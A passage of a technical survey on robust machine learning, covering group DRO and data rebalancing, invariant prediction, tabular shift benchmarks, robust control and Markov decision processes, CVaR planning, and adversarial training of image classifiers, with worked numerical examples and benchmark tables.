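|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on parameter size | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, both methods reached at least 99 percent accuracy on every group of the training data, and group DRO brought little or no gain on two of the three data sets. A penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size, or stopping after a few passes through the data, prevents the network from fitting every training example. ERM then sacrifices accuracy on the smallest group, which is correct if only the average matters. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on the worst group was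 36 percent, while group DRO's was 97.5 percent. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 1 to 3 points below ERM's. The strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

Even a regularised model generalises less well on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 images of waterbirds on land as for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

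Language modelling is less prone to the zero-loss problem. A text can continue in many ways, so a model that predicts the next word keeps some loss on every kind of text and has to trade lower loss on some kinds for higher loss on others. Sagawa and colleagues point out that such trade-offs arise naturally in generative modelling. Oren and colleagues had earlier applied group DRO there to shifts between sources of data. A reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer, is more like the classifiers above. If it is large enough to memorise its comparisons, reweighting them should do little without regularisation.

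### Rebalancing the data

Group DRO adjusts its group weights throughout training. A method that needs less computation equalises the groups once, before training starts. Sagawa and colleagues tested a version that samples every group equally often. Its worst-group accuracy came within 6 points of group DRO's on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on MultiNLI it was 65 percent, compared with 66 for ERM and 78 for group DRO.

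Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, ran a broader comparison on the same three data sets and a fourth of online comments labelled toxic or not. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. One of the methods, subsampling, discards cases until every group is the same size as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

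| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling of groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO leads on average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, subsampling averaged 82.2 percent and group DRO 81.3, and subsampling trained seven times faster. ERM also did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where it reached 64 percent on Waterbirds even though they also chose the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The search over learning rates, batch sizes and penalties therefore probably accounts for much of the earlier gap between ERM and group DRO.

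Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. An engineer who can get only a few group labels should use them for the validation set.

Discarding data can help because a shortcut stops being useful once the groups are equal in size. If half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds stand on land, the background does not help to predict the type of bird. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) also gives a geometric reason, proving that balancing the groups lowers worst-group error for a support vector machine when the data have heavy tails. The machine's boundary depends on the most extreme cases. When tails are heavy, a large group tends to contain more of these than a small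 one, and they push the boundary into the region where the small group's cases lie.

Last-layer retraining takes even less computation. The engineer trains a network with ERM, then refits only the final linear layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This works when the network has learned the right features but weighted them badly, and it has performed nearly as well as group DRO on the same kinds of image benchmark.

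### Relations that stay the same across environments

All these methods protect against new mixtures of known groups. Invariant prediction aims to protect against a wider range of changes. It uses data from several environments, such as hospitals or years, to look for relations between inputs and outcomes that hold in all of them, in the hope that they will also hold in a new one. The reasoning is that if certain inputs cause the outcome, their relation to it should survive changes elsewhere, whereas a correlation without causation may not.

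For example, suppose a classifier can classify a bird by either its background or its shape. The background gives the right answer for 95 percent of birds in one environment and 85 percent in another, while shape gives it for 80 percent in both. ERM chooses the background, which is right for 90 percent on average. Group DRO also chooses the background, because its worst accuracy of 85 percent is higher than shape's 80 percent. An invariant method chooses shape, because the background's accuracy differs between the environments. In a third environment, where the background matches the bird only 10 percent of the time, shape is still right for 80 percent.

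The best-known method of this type is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns features for which the same linear classifier is optimal in every environment. It depends on strong assumptions. The training environments must differ in the respect that will later change. If the background were right for 90 percent of birds in both environments, the training data would contain no evidence that it is unreliable. The recorded inputs must also have a stable relation to the label, which they may not if an important variable is missing. In a new environment that resembles the old ones, relying on shape lowers accuracy, in this example by 10 points on average.

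Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested how well such methods work on images. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven data sets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They trained on all domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every domain. They compared nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM, group DRO with domains as groups, and several that match the distribution of features across domains. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

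ERM matched the state-of-the-art specialised methods across the data sets. On four of them, its average accuracy also beat the best previously published result, for example by 85.7 to 84.5 percent on PACS and by 67.5 to 65.5 percent on Office-Home. The comparison with earlier results favours ERM, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on some of these data sets, along with random crops and colour changes. But the nine algorithms in DomainBed shared the same networks and image changes, so these can't explain how well ERM did against the others there.

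Much of the earlier literature also left unclear how researchers chose their settings. Choosing them using randomly held-out cases rests on different assumptions about the shift than choosing them using whole held-out domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. IRM did no better in the satellite-image test described earlier.

### Robust training under real shifts in tables

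In image data, mostly the inputs shift, since a person can usually label a picture correctly by looking at it. In tabular data, the relation between inputs and outcome changes more often, because tables omit more of the relevant information. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined census and traffic data and found 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Using the decomposition by Cai and colleagues, they attributed 80 percent of these drops mainly to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

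Liu and colleagues then compared 22 methods on seven selected shifts, using more than 86,000 model configurations. The ranking of methods changed from shift to shift. DRO methods, built on neural networks, were competitive on three shifts and worse on the other four, and their results varied widely with their hyperparameters. Ensembles of decision trees did well on six of the seven shifts, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods when conditions changed, so their advantage may come from a better fit to the original data. DRO improved markedly when tuned on a small sample from the new setting, but worst-case methods are meant to work without such a sample.

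*Management Science* published a revised version of this benchmark in 2026 under the title *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, by Namkoong, who also co-wrote the benchmark, analysed about 10,000 DRO models to see which design choices affected accuracy in a new state. The type of model mattered most, with trees far more accurate than the others, and the effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent across prediction tasks. DRO was unreliable even when judged on the worst state.

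Namkoong also found that the worst-case distribution the adversary chose for a DRO model trained on Californian data looked unlike the data from any actual state. The model's accuracy was low even in California. When his team trained tree ensembles on such a worst-case distribution, performance in the worst of 50 states improved, but accuracy across the states dropped sharply. He concludes that researchers have picked ambiguity sets for mathematical convenience and should instead model them on observed shifts.

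*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives a later comparison of methods that have no group labels, with scores averaged over five tabular data sets (higher is better).

| Method | Overall score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
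| Chi-squared DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |

On average, chi-squared DRO scored about 3 points above the ERM network on the worst group and about 2 points below it overall. KL DRO averaged lower than the ERM network on both measures, but its results varied widely. Its worst-group score was nearly 10 points above the ERM network's on one data set and 9 points below on another. These tests involve changes in the proportions of subpopulations, the kind of shift the criteria were designed for, yet the gains over a good tree ensemble are still small.

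Some of the inconsistency arises because worst-case training protects most against the change that would raise the loss fastest, which may not be the change that occurs. In the two-product stocking test by Li and colleagues, DRO led to extra stock of the product whose shortages cost more. DRO could beat ERM when demand for that product rose. When demand rose mainly for the other product, DRO stayed close to ERM at a small radius, but its performance worsened as the radius grew far beyond the true shift.

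Researchers still recommend DRO for unforeseen conditions. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a methodological commentary that uses customer churn as its example, presents it as a practical way to account for uncertainty about future data. The benchmark results support DRO only for shifts that the engineer can describe well enough to include in the ambiguity set.

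For other shifts, better data can help more than a better objective. Liu and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on Californian census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7 percent in California and 71.4 percent in Puerto Rico. They fitted a separate model to each place and found that the two disagreed most on college-educated workers in fields such as business and education. These jobs depend on language, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, but the data did not include how well each person spoke English. Adding that variable raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7 percent. It brought no significant gain in South Dakota, where something else had changed.

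## Planning and control when the model of the world is wrong

When a system acts repeatedly, an error at one step changes the situation it faces at the next, whereas a classifier that misreads one photograph can still read the next one correctly. Suppose a learned model predicts each step of a robot's movement correctly 99 percent of the time, and one wrong prediction makes the rest of the forecast wrong. A 100-step plan then goes as forecast about 37 percent of the time.

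Planning also tends to favour actions that the model overrates. A planner takes the course of action with the highest estimated value, which may be highest because the action is good or because the model's estimate is too high. If ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.54 on average. The planner's predicted gain is therefore 1.54 on average, while the actual gain is 0. With a thousand such actions, the average predicted gain would be 3.24.

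Dietterich points out that the best solution to an optimisation problem often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, which is where the model is most likely to be wrong. For example, the shortest path past an obstacle runs right along its edge, where a small error in the map can cause a collision.

### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

Control engineers met this problem decades ago. Their standard design for minimising an average penalty, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumes that a machine follows known linear equations with added random noise. The penalty grows with the square of the machine's deviations and of the control effort. A filter estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, and the controller acts on that estimate.

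If the controller can observe the state exactly, it needs no filter, and the optimal design is guaranteed to remain stable as long as the actuator has more than half the strength that the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such guarantee holds once a filter is added.

He proved this with an example that has two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let the actuator deliver m times the force in the model, so that m = 1 means the model is right. Let f be the strength of the controller's reaction to the estimated state, and d the strength of the filter's reaction to measurements. The system can be stable only if

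1 − (d + f − 4) / (2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

At the moderate setting f = d = 4.24, the system becomes unstable once the actuator is 5.6 percent stronger than modelled. At f = d = 10,000, an excess of one part in 100 million is enough. With exact observation of the state, the same system would be stable for every m above 2/f. Doyle also noted that the margin shrinks as designers assume more noise or penalise control effort less, two adjustments engineers had often made to reduce a system's sensitivity.

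The LQG design is optimal for the noise in its model, but its average cost contains no term for an error in the actuator's strength. H-infinity control replaces the random noise with an adversarial disturbance. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a disturbance that can take any form as long as its total energy stays within a limit, and the designer minimises the worst resulting cost. This also protects against some errors in the model. An actuator that is too strong adds an unplanned force, which acts like a disturbance that depends on the system's own behaviour. If the system amplifies disturbances by at most a factor of β, and the model error feeds back less than 1/β of the amplified signal, the effect shrinks on each pass round the loop.

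Mixed control minimises the average cost (the "H2" criterion) subject to a limit on the worst case. A machine with a single state x that changes at the rate a·x + u + w, where w is the disturbance, illustrates the trade-off. The model has a = 1, so deviations grow unless corrected. The controller applies u = −k·x, which stabilises the machine only if k is greater than a, and the cost is x² + u². Under random noise of unit intensity the average cost is (1 + k²) / (2(k − a)), and the worst cost per unit of disturbance energy is (1 + k²) / (k − a)².

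| Design | Gain k | Average cost | Worst-case cost | Average cost if a is really 2.3 | Longest delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 2.41 | 2.41 | 3.41 | 29.9 | 0.52 s |
| Worst case at most 2.25 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.25 | 5.95 | 0.40 s |
| Worst case at most 1.21 | 11.44 | 6.31 | 1.21 | 7.21 | 0.13 s |

The mild limit raises the average cost by 7 percent but cuts the cost by four fifths when the model is badly wrong. The strict limit makes the average cost 2.6 times as high when the model is right, and still does worse than the mild limit when a is 2.3. The last column shows how long the controller's commands can be delayed before the machine becomes unstable, if a is measured per second. None of the three designs accounts for delay, and the two that guard better against disturbances tolerate less of it.

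The exact mixed problem is difficult for larger systems. According to *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (2024), Megretski showed that its solution has infinite order whenever the worst-case limit has any effect, so a controller with finite memory cannot implement it. Engineers therefore usually minimise an upper bound on the average cost. Pai and colleagues prove that in this version any controller at which the slope of the objective is zero is optimal, which helps methods that improve a controller by small steps. Their proof covers only controllers that observe the state exactly, so it does not apply to designs with a filter like Doyle's.

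*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) lists other ways to interpolate between the two criteria. One is Whittle's 1981 risk-sensitive control, which applies the tilted loss to the total cost of a run.

### Planning with a set of possible models

Many problems do not fit linear equations. The usual model for them is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s and takes an action a, and the probability of each next state s′ depends only on s and a. Every transition has a cost c(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later costs count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The lowest expected total cost from each state, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

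V(s) = min over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [c(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. The equation reduces a long plan to a series of one-step choices, since V(s′) already accounts for everything that follows.

Engineers estimate the probabilities p from data. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) warn that these estimates are often far from accurate and that the best policy can be very sensitive to them. A robust Markov decision process replaces each p(· | s, a) with a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions, and looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that under a condition discussed below, the answer satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

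V(s) = min over a of max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [c(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

To solve this equation, a program starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. When the sets are confidence regions around the estimated probabilities, the robust version takes only modestly more computation than the ordinary one. If the sets contain the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence, then with at least 95 percent confidence the policy does no worse than its computed worst case. Like the radius of an ambiguity set, these regions account for sampling error but not for later changes in the true probabilities.

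Suppose a delivery robot has to get past ten crossings. At each one, the short way takes 1 minute, or 10 minutes if it is blocked, and the long way always takes 3. According to the model, the chance of a blockage is 0.1, so the short way averages 1.9 minutes. A planner that relies on the model chooses the short way every time, for an expected total of 19 minutes.

Now suppose the chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. We solve the robust equation backwards from the last crossing, where the short way takes 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 minutes on average in the worst case. The long way takes only 3 minutes, so the remaining time from there is 3 minutes. At the ninth crossing the comparison is the same, and the remaining time is 6 minutes. The same holds at every earlier crossing, so the robust policy always takes the long way, for a total of 30 minutes.

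### Why the solvable version is too cautious

The calculation lets the adversary set the chance of a blockage to 0.3 at every crossing. Iyengar's result needs this condition, which he calls rectangularity and describes as a form of independence, in which the adversary's choice for one state and action does not limit its choices anywhere else. The worst case over the whole model then splits into a separate worst case for each step, which the Bellman equation can handle. El Ghaoui and Nilim arrived at a similar equation while working on aircraft routing. By Iyengar's account, they did not recognise in an early version of their work how much depended on this condition.

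The caution builds up over a long plan. Under the rectangular adversary, a trip with ten blockages is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely as in the model. If at most one crossing could have a 0.3 chance of blockage, ten short ways would average at most 20.8 minutes, and the robust policy's 30 minutes would be needlessly slow. Whether the caution is excessive depends on what raises the chance of blockage. A flood could raise it to 0.3 at all ten crossings, and the short ways would then average 37 minutes.

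The rectangular adversary can also change its choice each time the system returns to the same state, which is why Iyengar considers the assumption especially troublesome when a plan has no fixed end. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions every second step. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the agent does not know which is which. Without memory, the best policy is to choose at random, which guarantees a return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A policy that tries one action and then sticks with the right one guarantees 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. If the adversary could swap the two actions between visits, memory would not improve the guarantee.

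Giving up rectangularity makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems. The proof uses a map of towns joined by one-way roads and a traveller who has no decisions to make:

1. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, just as those out of it do. This condition links the adversary's choices across towns.
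2. The traveller earns 1 on each visit to the home town, so the adversary wants to delay every return.
3. The average time between returns cannot exceed the number of towns. The adversary can achieve the lowest conceivable return only if some round trip visits each town exactly once.

Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a round trip exists, a classic NP-hard problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that without any structure on the set, even approximating the worst case is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the Bellman update is also no longer guaranteed to shrink errors.

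A common intermediate condition, s-rectangularity, links the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state but keeps its choices in different states independent. It keeps the problem solvable and can make policies less cautious. It would not help the delivery robot, because each crossing is a separate state.

The National Academies warn that a single robust solution may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They recommend research on combining robustness with real-time adaptation, for example by switching between models.

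### One budget for the whole plan

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, limit the adversary over the whole plan instead of at each step. The adversary may multiply each transition probability by some factor, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1 and the product of the factors along any path is at most η. They prove that the worst expected cost equals the CVaR of the total cost at α = 1/η. Minimising the average cost of the worst tenth of runs therefore also minimises the worst expected cost when η = 10.

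In the proof, the adversary's factors multiply into a single factor for the whole path, because a path's probability is the product of its step probabilities. This factor lies between 0 and η, and it averages 1 under the original probabilities because the new path probabilities must add up to 1. The definition of CVaR as a worst case allows exactly these weights. Conversely, any such weighting of paths splits into factors for each step, if those factors can depend on the path so far.

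For the delivery robot, a budget of 3 gives a worst case between the extremes.

| What the adversary may do | Ten short ways | Ten long ways |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 min | 30 min |
| Triple the chance of a blockage at one crossing | 20.8 min | 30 min |
| Make any path up to three times as likely (CVaR at α = 1/3) | 28.4 min | 30 min |
| Triple the chance of a blockage at every crossing | 37 min | 30 min |

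With the budget spread over the trip, the short routes are still better. The guarantee would not hold in the flood, where the average is 37 minutes, far above 28.4.

Dietterich compares two distributions of total return to show what this protection sacrifices. Under the policy with the best average, most runs do well but a long tail do poorly, and the worst tenth average 3.06. The policy with the best CVaR at α = 0.1 raises the average of the worst tenth to 3.94 but gives up a significant share of the high returns. He thinks this is worthwhile when, for example, a policy with a good average would let an endangered species die out a quarter of the time.

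Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1, hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the run, and 5 percent of moves go in a random direction. They planned on one map, then ran each policy 400 times on maps in which each obstacle had a 50 percent chance of being shifted by one cell. The policy that minimised average cost failed more than 120 times, while the policy for α = 0.11 failed 5 times. On successful runs, their average costs were 18.1 and 18.9 respectively. This 4 percent difference understates the extra distance, because the shortest route takes 48 moves and discounting gives later moves less weight.

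The theorem does not explain this success because, like CVaR for a predictor, it covers only events that are possible under the model, and a shifted obstacle can cause a collision where the model had none. The cautious policy did well because it kept its distance from obstacles, which also helped when they moved by one cell.

Finding the policy with the best CVaR is harder than Chow and colleagues believed. Their algorithm plans step by step and includes the remaining budget in the state. If the robot starts with a budget of 3 and the adversary triples the chance of a blockage at the first crossing, no budget remains after a blockage. The budget rises to 3.9 after a clear crossing, because the adversary had to make that outcome less likely.

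Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy but can fail to find the best one, however finely the program divides the budget. The recursion picks the best action separately for each budget that the adversary might assign to a state. A real policy must fix its actions before the adversary divides the budget, so the recursion can return a value that no policy achieves. Several algorithms had already relied on the recursion, and Hau and colleagues note that the error also affects work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

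Godbout and Durand (*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025) found a case in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every starting budget, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk. Planners can also track the cost so far instead of the remaining budget. This gives correct answers but takes more computation, because the cost so far has no natural upper limit. Godbout and Durand's result does not affect the equivalence between CVaR and the adversary or the failure rates measured on the grid, although the policy with 5 failures may not have been the best one for its α.

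### Approximations in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, when there are too many states to list or nobody knows the transition probabilities. Solving the robust Bellman equation is rarely practical in these cases, so engineers use three approximations.

Domain randomisation draws simulator properties such as friction, mass or motor strength at random from a chosen range for each training run, and the policy learns to do well on average over the draws. This is ERM over a range of simulators, not a worst-case method, and the width of the range determines how cautious the policy becomes. If the chance of a blockage varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, the short way averages 2.8 minutes and the trained robot takes it. If the range extends to 0.4, the average is 3.25 minutes and the robot takes the long way.

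Training against a learned adversary comes closer to the worst case. A second policy controls part of the simulator, for instance by pushing a walking robot, and learns to make the first policy fail. Training alternates between the two policies, much as group DRO alternates between reweighting the data and updating the model. The strength of the pushes corresponds to the radius. Training produces a strong adversary but doesn't prove that it is the strongest possible, so the first policy has no worst-case guarantee.

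The single-state machine shows how the results can differ. Suppose the parameter *a* can lie anywhere from −0.3 to 2.3, with the model's value of 1 in the middle. The table shows the average cost under random noise for the best gain each kind of training could find.

| Training | Gain k | Cost if a = 1 | Cost averaged over the range | Cost if a = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the model alone | 2.41 | 2.41 | 4.16 | 29.9 |
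| With a drawn at random | 3.33 | 2.60 | 2.93 | 5.86 |
| With an adversary choosing a | 4.81 | 3.17 | 3.30 | 4.81 |

Each kind of training does best under the conditions it assumes. When the model is right, the adversarial controller has a 31 percent higher control cost than the ordinary one. It also becomes unstable at a delay of 0.29 seconds, compared with 0.40 for the randomised controller and 0.52 for the ordinary one. Engineers could also vary the delay in training, but only if they think to do so.

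A policy trained with randomisation can also learn to identify the conditions it is in. In Grand-Clément's example, a policy with memory that trained on both versions of the problem could learn to try one action and then stick with the right one, while a policy without memory could only learn a compromise.

The remaining approximation, pessimism, is for policies that learn from recorded data and cannot experiment. In such data, an action can look good because of a few lucky tries. Suppose one action has an average return of 10 over 100 tries, another has an average of 12 over 4 tries, and single returns have a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting two standard errors from each average leaves 9.4 for the first and 9.0 for the second, so the pessimistic policy chooses the first. This amounts to a rectangular robust model with a larger set of possibilities for actions that have less data. If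 the second action is in fact better, the policy will keep choosing the worse one, because it collects no new data that could correct the estimate.

An action with no recorded tries gets an unlimited penalty, so the policy stays within what the data cover. But the penalty depends on the number of tries, not on when they happened, so an action with thousands of old records gets almost no penalty even if conditions have since changed.

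## Protecting against perturbed inputs, and proving the protection

A robust planner allows for errors in its model of how the world responds to actions, but a system can also fail because its input is slightly wrong, as when sensor noise or an attacker alters the image it receives. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer.

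Let x be an input with correct answer y, and let δ be a perturbation added to x. Researchers usually limit δ to a norm ball, the set of all perturbations no larger than some radius. The most common version, the max norm, lets each number in the input change by at most the radius. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual radius is 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps on a screen's brightness scale.

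Within the ball, a classifier can offer three levels of protection:

- **Random perturbations.** The answer is usually right under noise from a stated distribution. The share of draws that leave it right is the input's probabilistic robustness.
- **Most perturbations.** The answer is right for at least a share 1 − ρ of the draws, where ρ is a small tolerance.
- **All perturbations.** No perturbation in the ball makes the answer wrong. This is adversarial robustness.

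These levels differ greatly when an input contains many numbers. For example, a classifier might give each of the 3,072 numbers a weight of +1 or −1, add up the weighted numbers and answer according to the sign of the total. Uniform random noise in the ball shifts the total by a standard deviation of about 1, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who moves every number in the harmful direction as far as the ball allows shifts it by 96. If an input's total is 5, the attacker can easily flip the answer, but only about one random perturbation in 3 million does.

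Random testing can miss even fairly large flaws. If a model fails on 1 percent of the perturbations of an input, 100 random checks will all pass 37 percent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training case with the worst loss in its ball:

min over networks of the average over cases (x, y) of max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)

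Wasserstein DRO also moves the cases, but shares one budget among them, whereas here each case has its own limit. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each number in the input.
3. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
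4. Pull any number that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeat from step 2, often ten times.
5. Update the network to reduce its loss on the resulting input.

Training against a weak attack may give little protection against a stronger one. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports a network trained against a single-step attack that classified 87 percent of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 0.01 percent under a many-step attack. The same type of network trained with PGD scored 82 percent on clean images and 46 percent under the many-step attack. Accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on accuracy against the worst perturbation, because a better attack might lower it. Many researchers report results under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

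PGD training fits only the attacked images, and accuracy on clean ones falls. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, lets the engineer choose how much accuracy to give up. A network can fail under attack because it already misclassifies the clean input, or because a perturbation pushes a correctly classified input across the boundary between classes. TRADES has a separate term for each:

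loss(x, y) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the network's class probabilities, and the attack seeks the δ that maximizes the KL divergence. The first term rewards accuracy on clean inputs. The KL term rewards stability, meaning similar outputs throughout the ball, whether or not they are right. Setting λ to zero gives ERM, and increasing λ makes the network more stable but less accurate.

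### Between random noise and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a measure that can be adjusted between average and worst-case loss. For each input, they raise the loss under each perturbation to a power q, average over the perturbations, and take the q-th root. The result is the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the worst loss as q grows. For example, if 1 percent of perturbations give a loss of 5 and the rest give 0.1, the result is about 0.15 at q = 1, 3.2 at q = 10 and 4.8 at q = 100.

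The score is hard to estimate at large q because a few rare perturbations dominate the average. If 100 random draws all miss the bad 1 percent, the estimate is 0.1 at every q. Rice and colleagues start from ordinary noise and gradually increase the probability of drawing high-loss perturbations, using the gradient to find them. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at q = 1,000, random sampling gave 1.2 and their method gave 5.0 with the same number of steps. A PGD attack reached 18.1, but part of that gap may not be estimation error, since even at q = 1,000 the true score can be well below the maximum loss. Their method takes so much computation that they had difficulty using it for training on CIFAR-10.

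A power of 100 also means little to an engineer who has to choose it. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses the tolerance ρ and counts an input as a failure only if more than a share ρ of its perturbations produce a wrong answer. Its training algorithm applies CVaR to the perturbations of a single image instead of to different cases. It draws several perturbations of each image and updates the network to reduce the loss on the worst fraction ρ of them.

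The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Images right under at least 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| TRADES | 80.4% | 48.5% | 78.7% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Their method kept nearly all of ERM's clean accuracy and had the best result in the last column, but it gave no protection against the attack. It therefore suits engineers who are worried about sensor noise rather than an adversary.

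Probabilistic robustness also depends on which noise the engineer assumes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, search for the noise distribution within the perturbation ball that causes the most errors. They search among mixtures of a few Gaussians, whose positions and widths can depend on the image. At a radius of 16/255, one ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave the right answer under 97 percent of uniform perturbations, 95 percent of Gaussian ones and 76 percent of those from the distribution they found. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. If the search could use any distribution, it could put all the probability on the single worst perturbation, and the measure would become adversarial robustness. The 76 percent therefore depends on the family of mixtures, much as a DRO guarantee depends on its ambiguity set.

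### Which training wins on random noise

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 trained networks, 7 data sets and 10 network designs. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its two noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Images right under at least 99% of perturbations, radius 0.03 | Average share of perturbations right, radius 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the data |
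|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 47.1% | 3 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 70.5% | 3 |
| CVaR (Robey and colleagues) | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 68.3% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 95.5% | 160 |

KL-PGD finds perturbations the way TRADES does, then trains on them the way PGD does. AT-PR looks for the failing perturbation with the largest region of failures around it. Adversarial training usually beat the methods designed for random noise on probabilistic robustness, the measure those methods target, and it also protected against attacks. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that engineers may have little practical need for special methods to improve probabilistic robustness. However, the six adversarial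 methods had clean accuracy 7 to 21 points lower than ERM on this network.

*PRBench* and Robey and colleagues disagree partly because they count different images. *PRBench* excludes misclassified images, on the grounds that a stable wrong answer isn't robustness, and criticises Robey and colleagues' code for including them. In Robey and colleagues' published formula, however, an image that stays misclassified when perturbed counts as a failure, so including it lowers the score.

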